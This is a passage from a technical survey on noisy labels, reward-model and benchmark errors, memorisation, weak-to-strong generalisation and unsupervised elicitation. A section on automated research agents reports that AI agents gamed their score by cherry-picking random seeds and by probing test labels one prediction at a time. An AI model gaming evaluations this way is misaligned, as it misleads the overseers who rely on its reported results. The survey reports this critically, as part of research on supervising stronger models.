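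*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models on personal preferences of this kind. No model exceeded 76% in any domain, although an oracle was almost perfect. The shortfall comes mainly from the models' failure to capture individual tastes, and very little of it comes from noise.

### How often people agree about AI answers

Published agreement rates for human preference data vary widely, partly because some developers discard disagreements before calculating agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs.

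By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. The researchers recruited specialists and trained them carefully, but they also kept only the three closest of up to five annotations per pair and dropped pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. Such filtering can create agreement even among random votes. With only two options, for example, the three closest of five votes always match. A kappa calculated after filtering therefore can't be used to estimate a noise ceiling.

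### How close reward models come

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer that a person chose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced one such test, PPE, which uses real human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports PPE scores of 59% to 64% for earlier open reward models, 68% for GPT-4o, and 77.3% and 79.8% for its own two best models. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on voters' choices in an online arena. A proprietary model scored between 72% and 88%, depending on the subject, and a public one between 57% and 71%. Both did best on mathematics, where the better answer is often clear.

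Noise can't explain all of the weaker model's errors, because both models were scored against the same labels. On coding questions, the proprietary model matched 73.9% of voters' choices and the public model matched 57.3%. Even if the proprietary model were perfect and every mismatch were a voter's mistake, the public model would be right only about 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because it uses only 195 pairs.

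This argument fails if the better score is inflated. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks for labels that stronger models were *more* likely to contradict, which suggests the labels are wrong. On the preference items flagged as mislabelled, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. The model may have been trained on the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. PPE was not among the seven, but the finding is a reason not to treat the Skywork scores as proof of a high ceiling.

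Adding up many votes helps to separate noise from bias, because random errors cancel out while shared errors remain. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30). But the votes had a clear winner for 23 pairs of models, and each of these two judges picked that winner in 22 of them. Noisy votes therefore probably explain much of their disagreement with individual voters. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and reached a clear conclusion on only 14 of the 23 pairs, and half of those conclusions were the opposite of the voters', which looks like bias.

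Cases where several judges contradict the same voter are harder to interpret. Three of the judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles in which all three made a choice. If their disagreements had been independent, the expected rate would have been 3.5%. The voter may have been wrong, or the judges may share a bias, and we can't tell which from a single vote. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team, in which voters agreed with twelve judges only 60.6% of the time when the judges were unanimous. If the judges were always right in those battles, almost 40% of the votes were mistakes. That would be surprisingly many, given that some reward models match more than 70% of votes elsewhere, so shared bias probably plays a part.

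Making the judges more consistent does little to improve their agreement with human votes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging out the effects of judge choice and prompt wording raised agreement with individual Arena votes by only 1.3 points, to 69.6%.

### Errors in benchmarks

If errors in answer keys affect all models equally, correcting them should raise scores without changing the models' ranking. Two large audits in 2026 found roughly this. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. It confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Seven models gained 7.8 to 11.5 points on the corrected test, and none overtook another. But on the revised questions alone, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%,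 and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Because the reviewers used models' answers to find and repair errors, the new keys may lean slightly towards those answers.

The other audit covered FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The rankings stayed similar and all models' scores rose, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on the main set. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect model could have scored only about 58% on the old version.

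Errors can also reorder models, especially on easy tests where the best scores are close together. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reported that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were flawed. After revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. Small tests are also vulnerable. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a grading fault on one problem that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved. The test had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two points. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing flagged tasks from benchmarks for AI agents also changed models' ranks.

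For human preferences, known errors explain much less of the shortfall. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test data in HH-RLHF, an early and widely used preference dataset. A language model confirmed 191 errors among the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 pairs. Removing them raised a reward model's accuracy from 68.45% to 69.19%. That leaves almost 31 points unexplained, although the audit did not cover the other 8,102 pairs.

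Land and Bikel traced many wrong labels to the rules that benchmark designers used to create them. Some rules marked an answer correct because it met a format requirement, even when the other answer was better. Other errors came from older datasets that designers had copied without checking. A third group of items had no single best answer. They note that pairs of nearly equal answers may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are poor test items because the benchmark treats each label as the truth.

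## Do neural networks average out wrong labels or memorise them?

Neural networks tend to average out random errors first and memorise them later. Early in training, a network learns patterns that many examples share, and unrelated labelling mistakes largely cancel out. If training continues, a large enough network also memorises individual wrong labels, and its accuracy on new data usually falls.

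### Two findings that seem to conflict

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on labels chosen at random. A network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted every random label in the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, but scored 9.8% on the test set, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set and scored 86% on the test set. Another network fitted 95% of a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels required no new settings and only moderately more training time.

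This result undermined the standard explanation of why networks work on new data. Guarantees like those in the section on effective sample size are useful only if the model cannot fit every possible labelling of its training set, and these networks apparently can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a network's architecture alone usually doesn't explain its performance on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit is harmless.

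Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that networks can learn from data in which wrong labels vastly outnumber right ones. They kept a fixed set of clean labels, added a number of randomly labelled training images for each one, and tested the networks on clean data.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are correct | Test accuracy |
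|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | 70% |

The ImageNet score counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

On MNIST, the right digit received an average of 11 of each image's 101 labels, and each wrong digit received an average of 10. A vote among one image's labels would pick the right digit only about one time in six. To reach 91% accuracy, the network must have pooled evidence from many images of the same digit.

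Averaging over all the labels shows why this works. With α random labels per clean label, the average loss on an image is proportional to

−log p(right class) − α × (average of log p over all classes)

The first term favours the right class. The second is lowest when every class has the same probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong class. With ten classes and α = 100, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of 11/101 and each of the others 10/101. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network directly on this averaged loss, its accuracy did not fall as α rose. Ordinary training averages over only a small batch of examples at each step, so the random labels don't cancel completely. Larger batches gave better accuracy.

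The errors do not have to be evenly spread. In another MNIST test, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one, as the theory of relative signal strength predicts. But these errors depended only on the true digit, not on how the image looked, so the test provides little evidence about systematic errors.

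Networks needed much more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the totals are about 22,000 and 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The squared law for effective sample size predicts nearly the same increase. The right digit's lead over each wrong digit falls from 1/11 of all labels to 1/51, so the number of labels should grow by (51/11)², or about 21.5. The thresholds are round numbers from a graph, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a law derived for choosing between two classifiers is roughly right for neural networks too.

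### Shared patterns first, individual errors later

Zhang and colleagues gave each image a single label, which a network can memorise. In most of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the same image appeared many times with conflicting labels, and no network can fit them all. However, the conflict was not essential, because a control experiment with 2,500 clean labels gave almost identical accuracy when the noisy labels were put on new images instead.

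The number of clean labels also matters. Rolnick and colleagues held it constant, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced clean labels with random ones, so adding noise left fewer clean labels. As they randomised a larger share of the labels, test error rose steadily, even though the networks still fitted every training label. The networks evidently learned from the remaining clean labels and memorised the random ones.

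Neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out data peaked well before the networks had fitted the training labels, then declined as they fitted the noise. Over the same period, the networks' boundaries between classes became much more complicated.

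A simple calculation shows why networks learn the correct pattern before they memorise wrong labels. Suppose that 20% of dog photographs are labelled "cat". Each photograph pushes on the network's parameters in proportion to the gap between its label and the network's prediction. At first, the network gives "dog" a probability of about 0.5 for every photograph, so each pushes equally hard and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by four to one. Once the probability of "dog" reaches 0.8, each wrong label pushes four times as hard as each correct one, and the two sides balance. A network that could not distinguish the photographs would stop there, still predicting "dog" for all of them, but a large network uses details specific to each mislabelled photograph to fit its wrong label.

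In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that even a linear classifier can first learn the true classes and then memorise the wrong labels, if the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. They also trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. It at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later switched to the wrong labels.

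Early stopping uses this order by ending training when held-out accuracy peaks. The held-out labels can contain errors if the errors are random, because random flips preserve the ranking of models. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, also slowed memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data.

Memorisation may also be concentrated in one part of the network. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that it occurs mainly in the last few layers, while earlier layers learn general features that label noise hardly affects.

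### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

If a network has memorised its wrong labels, will more data repair the damage? Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their test error as the amount of noisy data grows without limit:

- **Benign:** the error falls to the lowest level that any classifier could reach.
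- **Tempered:** the error settles above that level but below the level of random guessing.
- **Catastrophic:** the method ends up no better than random guessing.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers illustrate tempered and benign overfitting. Suppose that the classes are cleanly separated and 20% of labels flip at random. A classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training example will be wrong 20% of the time, however much data it has, which is tempered overfitting. A vote among the 11 most similar examples is wrong about 1% of the time. If the number of voters grows slowly with the dataset, the error from label noise disappears and the overfitting is benign. Overfitting is catastrophic when fitting a few bad points distorts predictions everywhere, as when a polynomial curve has to pass through all of them.

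Networks that fit all their training labels are tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained one to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different fractions of the labels flipped. Test error rose with the fraction flipped and levelled off above zero as the dataset grew. On a two-class version of MNIST, a network trained for a single pass over the data was benign, while an identical network trained until it fitted every label was tempered. These experiments used finite datasets, so they can only estimate what the error would be with unlimited data. Other researchers have proved that a perfect fit can be benign, but mostly for problems with more input dimensions than training examples.

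Whether a network averages out wrong labels or memorises them affects whether extra noisy labels are worth buying. The effective sample size formula relies on random errors continuing to cancel as data accumulate. If a network memorises every label, some of the harm from wrong labels remains, and stopping training earlier may help more than doubling the dataset.

### What the main remedies assume

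Researchers have proposed many ways to train on noisy labels without memorising the errors. The table shows test accuracies from a comparison by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The noise level was 40% in each test, with errors either spread evenly over the classes or directed from one class to another.

| Method | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, directed | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, directed |
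|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| Loss correction | 83.3% | 83.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| Robust loss | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

**Loss correction** uses a noise matrix, which gives the probability that an example of each true class receives each label. The method multiplies the network's prediction of the true class by this matrix to get the expected distribution of noisy labels. Training then compares this distribution with the labels in the data. For the radiologist in the first section, a 60% chance of a tumour becomes a 43% chance of a "tumour" label. The network can therefore fit the radiologist's labels on average while predicting the true class.

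The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that the designer can estimate the matrix accurately. With 100 classes, the matrix has 10,000 entries, which may be why loss correction did worse than plain training on CIFAR-100. The method also doesn't remove the incentive to memorise. If errors are evenly spread, the corrected loss on any single example is still lowest when the network predicts that example's given label.

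**Robust losses** limit the influence of any one example. The usual loss, −log p, grows without limit as the probability of the given label approaches zero, so a confident network receives a very strong push from each wrong label. The loss 1 − p never exceeds 1. It also has a useful property when errors are evenly spread. Summed over all K possible labels, it always equals K − 1, so purely random labels add the same amount to the loss of every model and do not change which model is best. But its pushes are weak when p is small, which slows learning on hard examples. The robust loss in the table, generalised cross-entropy, is a compromise:

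(1 − p^q) / q

The generalised cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. It equals 1 − p when q = 1 and approaches −log p as q approaches 0. Training with this loss beat plain training in three of the four tests but did worse on CIFAR-10 with directed errors, where the argument about evenly spread labels does not apply.

**Discarding high-loss examples** relies directly on early learning. The designer trains the network briefly, measures the loss on each example, and drops those with the highest losses, because their labels disagree most with the network's predictions. A single network may reinforce its own mistakes, so Co-teaching trains two, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. Hard examples with correct labels also have high losses, so they may be dropped too. Liu and colleagues point out that the remaining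 examples tend to be easy ones, which teach the network little and may not represent the full range of inputs. DivideMix, a more elaborate method, discards suspect labels but continues to learn from the images. It reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% evenly spread noise, against 62.9% for plain training.

**Early-learning regularisation**, Liu and colleagues' method, trains on all the examples. It adds a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same example. This gives clean labels more influence and wrong ones less, but only if the early predictions were mostly right.

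Systematic errors can break that assumption. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested several remedies on label errors that depended on the input. The most harmful errors were on clear-cut examples, far from the boundary between classes. On artificial data, such errors sharply reduced a plain network's accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. At 10% noise, both Co-teaching and CleanLab (which removes suspect labels) helped. At higher levels, CleanLab made little difference and Co-teaching did worse than no remedy. This is probably because similar examples with the same wrong label form a simple pattern, so the network learns it early and gives those examples a low loss.

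As the theory predicts, remedies also fail once a wrong label has become the most common one. Oyen and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with all the errors in each class assigned to one other class. CleanLab's accuracy was 83% when 40% of labels were wrong and 22% when 60% were. When the errors were instead spread over five wrong classes, its accuracy was still 82% with 60% of labels wrong.

### Ignoring the noise with a simple classifier

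Another way to prevent memorisation is to train only a model too simple to memorise much. Zhu and colleagues used DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images without labels, to turn each photograph into a list of numerical features. They then fitted a linear classifier to those features, treating the noisy labels as if they were clean. This method needs no noise matrix, and the noisy labels cannot damage the features because DINOv2 produces them without using the labels.

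In 2024 this method led five of the six categories of CIFAR-N, a benchmark of CIFAR photographs labelled by ordinary people. On the 100-class version it scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for ProMix, the best specialised method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. ProMix did better on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, with 96.3% against 95.7%.

Much of the lead may come from the quality of DINOv2's features, so the result does not show that noise correction is useless. The stronger evidence for ignoring the noise is that accuracy with pretrained features barely changed as Zhu and colleagues added random label errors, while the accuracy of a full network trained on the same labels fell steadily.

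### Pretraining language models on corrupted text

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise individual errors. Subramanyam and colleagues measured the effect of random corruption on a small model with eight layers. They trained it for a single pass on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. In up to half of the documents, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. At the highest noise level, about a quarter of all tokens were therefore random. They then fitted a formula to the test losses:

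loss = E + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

D is the number of training tokens, Q is the share of documents left intact, and E is the loss that remains with unlimited data. For web text, the fit gave E = 3.44, B = 1,442, β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. These values imply the following losses:

| Training tokens | No corrupted documents | Half of documents corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.42 | 4.73 |
| 1 billion | 3.83 | 3.96 |
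| 10 billion | 3.60 | 3.65 |

The harm shrinks as the dataset grows, as we would expect if random errors average out. The formula assumes that corruption doesn't change E, and this assumption fitted the measured losses well across all three dataset sizes.

In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, loss depends on the amount of data D through D^β, so the effective amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β), where Q is data quality. They interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality, but that would require γ/β to be below 1. For web text γ/β is about 1, so corrupting half of the documents raises the loss about as much as deleting them. The untouched tokens in the corrupted documents apparently contributed little, perhaps because the text around them was garbled.

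A second experiment, on English-to-German translation, gave an exponent of about 0.7. The corruption replaced half of the tokens in each affected sentence pair with blanks. Corrupting half of the pairs left about 62% of the effective data, so the corrupted pairs still had some value. Blanks do not introduce wrong words, and the intact parts of the two sentences can still show which words correspond.

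Both experiments used small models and random corruption, so the results may not hold for text that repeats the same false claim. In supervised fine-tuning, developers also often make several passes over a much smaller dataset than in pretraining, which gives a model more chances to memorise wrong answers, as the image classifiers did.

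## Can a model outperform the supervisor that labelled its data?

A model can outperform its supervisor when the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the pattern behind the correct labels. Random mistakes are harder to learn until the model starts to memorise individual examples. When the supervisor is a weaker model, some of its mistakes are systematic, so a stronger model trained on its labels usually outperforms it but copies some of its errors.

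### Learning from many weak players

Suppose three chess players have each mastered one phase of the game: the opening, the middlegame or the endgame. In the other two phases, they choose at random among ten legal moves. If the phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 40% of the time. A model trained on all their games learns to give the best move in any position a probability of 40% and each of the other nine about 7%. The model plays perfectly if it always picks the most probable move, but no better than the players if it picks moves at random with those probabilities.

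A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable option. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model that exactly reproduces the average of its experts cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a vote among the experts, and it beats them all whenever the result of that vote would beat them all.

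To test whether a model can outperform the players it learns from, researchers trained small language models on written records of online chess games. The first model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a temperature near 0, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the share of positions in which it chose the best move from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot, as we would expect if weak players occasionally make blunders that most others would avoid.

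The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied. In common positions, the moves in its training data were more alike than those in the other two sets. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 may share gaps in their knowledge, which a vote cannot correct. But three models are little evidence, and the two that improved both stopped near 1500, which may be the limit for a small model that isn't given the board position. The researchers also caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

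### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model labels the data for a more capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise models that know more than they do. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

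PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. In one test, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6% taught a classifier built on a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%. The PGR was therefore 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A weaker student of the same teacher reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 58%. A high PGR does not necessarily mean a good model.

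The main experiments used language models up to the size of GPT-4:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers; up to about 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
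| Human preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the answers first, without the preferences |

The confidence method replaces each training label with a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's current answer. When the student confidently gives a different answer from the teacher, training then pushes it less strongly toward the teacher's label. When the size gap between teacher and student was largest, the method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or even did harm when the two models were close in size.

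### Why students copy some mistakes

Burns and colleagues also compared a weak model's labels with other labels that had the same error rate. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched the teacher's, the student became far more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to a weak model's labels. The student recovered roughly the weak model's accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

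A more extreme test made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's answer to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

A student can copy its teacher's mistakes without memorising individual wrong labels. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's errors. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the student's agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to when to stop. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping when accuracy on the teacher's labels peaked. If the errors had been random flips, noisy held-out labels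 would have been good enough for choosing when to stop.

Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when the teachers are people. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a very capable model may predict human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Where a weak model is consistently wrong, its labels have a relative signal strength of zero. A student trained on those labels can correct the errors only if it has relevant knowledge from another source.

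Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can outperform its teacher by recognising which inputs are alike. Suppose the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours". A student that recognises the two sentences as similar will tend to give them the same label. To copy the mistake, it would also have to get many similar reviews wrong, which would increase its training loss. Lang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the student's true error that applies when mislabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually treats neighbours alike. A student that only counts words gains nothing in this example,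 because it can fit the rule perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible".

For numerical targets, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relationship between the student's improvement and its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The teacher's error and the student's error are each measured as the mean squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 10 − 4 = 6.

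In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point in space, and error is squared distance. The predictions the student can make form a region, which must include the truth. Training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving towards the truth. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. In effect, the student drops the part of the teacher's error that it cannot reproduce.

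The region is convex if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also allow for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, which adds some error terms to their result. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification.

The misfit is useful because a developer can measure it without correct labels. But if the student is flexible enough to match the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. For similar reasons, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends using a teacher whose confidence matches its accuracy and advises against training the student for too long.

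### Learning from its own labels

A model trained on noisy labels can sometimes improve by relabelling its training data with its own predictions and training again on the new labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) proved that this can work even though the second round adds no new information from outside.

The proof covers two classes separated by a straight boundary with a gap around it, where each label flips at random with probability η. The first model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. Further away, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, so the model's predictions are more accurate than the labels it was given. The second round of training therefore starts with cleaner labels. In simulation, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the gap was wide, but made no difference when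 it was narrow.

The guarantee applies when η is close enough to one half and the number of examples is between d/(1 − 2η)² and d²/(1 − 2η)², where d is the number of input dimensions. These limits leave out constants and a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 0.45, the range is about 100,000 to 100 million examples. With too few examples, the first model's predictions are no better than the original labels. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof. Das and colleagues also prove that the squared law for noisy labels applies to any method in this setting, including retraining.

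In practice, it works better to retrain only on examples where the model's prediction matches the original label. Das and colleagues tested both versions on image labels with errors added deliberately to protect privacy:

| Dataset | Correct labels | First model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
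| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

In the noisiest CIFAR-100 test, the model's prediction matched the given label for only 11% of examples, but 76% of those labels were correct. With 100 classes, a wrong prediction seldom matches a wrong label by chance. Systematic errors that the model had learned would still pass the filter. The experiments also used 5,000 clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

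### Finding the labels to trust

Recent methods do almost as well as training on correct labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used one dataset with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then used the network to score the teacher's answers on other datasets and kept only the highest-scoring ones. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the answers they kept were correct.

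In one test, a teacher with 43.1% accuracy labelled general-knowledge questions for a student 13 times its size. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Measured by PGR, the student would have recovered 81% of the gap before learning anything from the teacher, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's starting score. On that scale, unfiltered labels gave 12% of the gain from correct labels, and filtered labels gave 96%.

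The filter also helped in mathematics, even though only 69% of the answers it kept were correct. A student trained on them by reinforcement learning scored 22.0%, compared with 19.6% for a student trained on unfiltered answers and 22.9% for one trained on correct answers. But the filter needs correct labels from a related task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

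AI agents have also developed weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak teacher, a stronger student and a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

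The score of 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. On mathematics problems, an agent found that the most frequent answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher.

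Tests on new data are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of input and combines the teacher's labels with the student's initial judgements. It had reached a PGR of 78% in the original experiment, but in production it improved accuracy by only half a point, within the margin of error. The student's initial judgements were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those judgements would have helped.

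In a later study, Anthropic had agents devise training to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

### Learning without a supervisor

A strong model may not need a teacher's labels if it already encodes the answers. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw those answers out using only unlabelled questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels every example and then changes any labels that contradict one another. The method then splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the others. After several rounds, the labels are consistent and each is easy to predict from the rest.

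*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels, and explains this as a form of regularisation. A flexible model can fit almost any set of labels, but its pretraining makes some sets much more probable than others, and choosing a probable set discourages arbitrary errors.

The weakness is that truth is not the only consistent pattern, since political statements can also be labelled consistently by party. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with statements that had both a factual rating and a political leaning. Given the task of judging whether the statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which almost all examples belonged to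 one class, and questions with no objective answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

### Does success on known answers carry over?

Researchers test all of these methods on tasks with known answers but intend them for tasks where nobody can check the answers. Standard test sets also tend to be balanced and have clear questions, so they may make the methods look better than they are. In real use, a developer might not notice a failure, because a model that had learned to sort statements by politics would still give confident and consistent answers.

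Another concern is that models may have seen the answers to common test questions during pretraining, which would make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment by Burns and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because its student models outperformed their teacher even though they had learned from images without any class labels.

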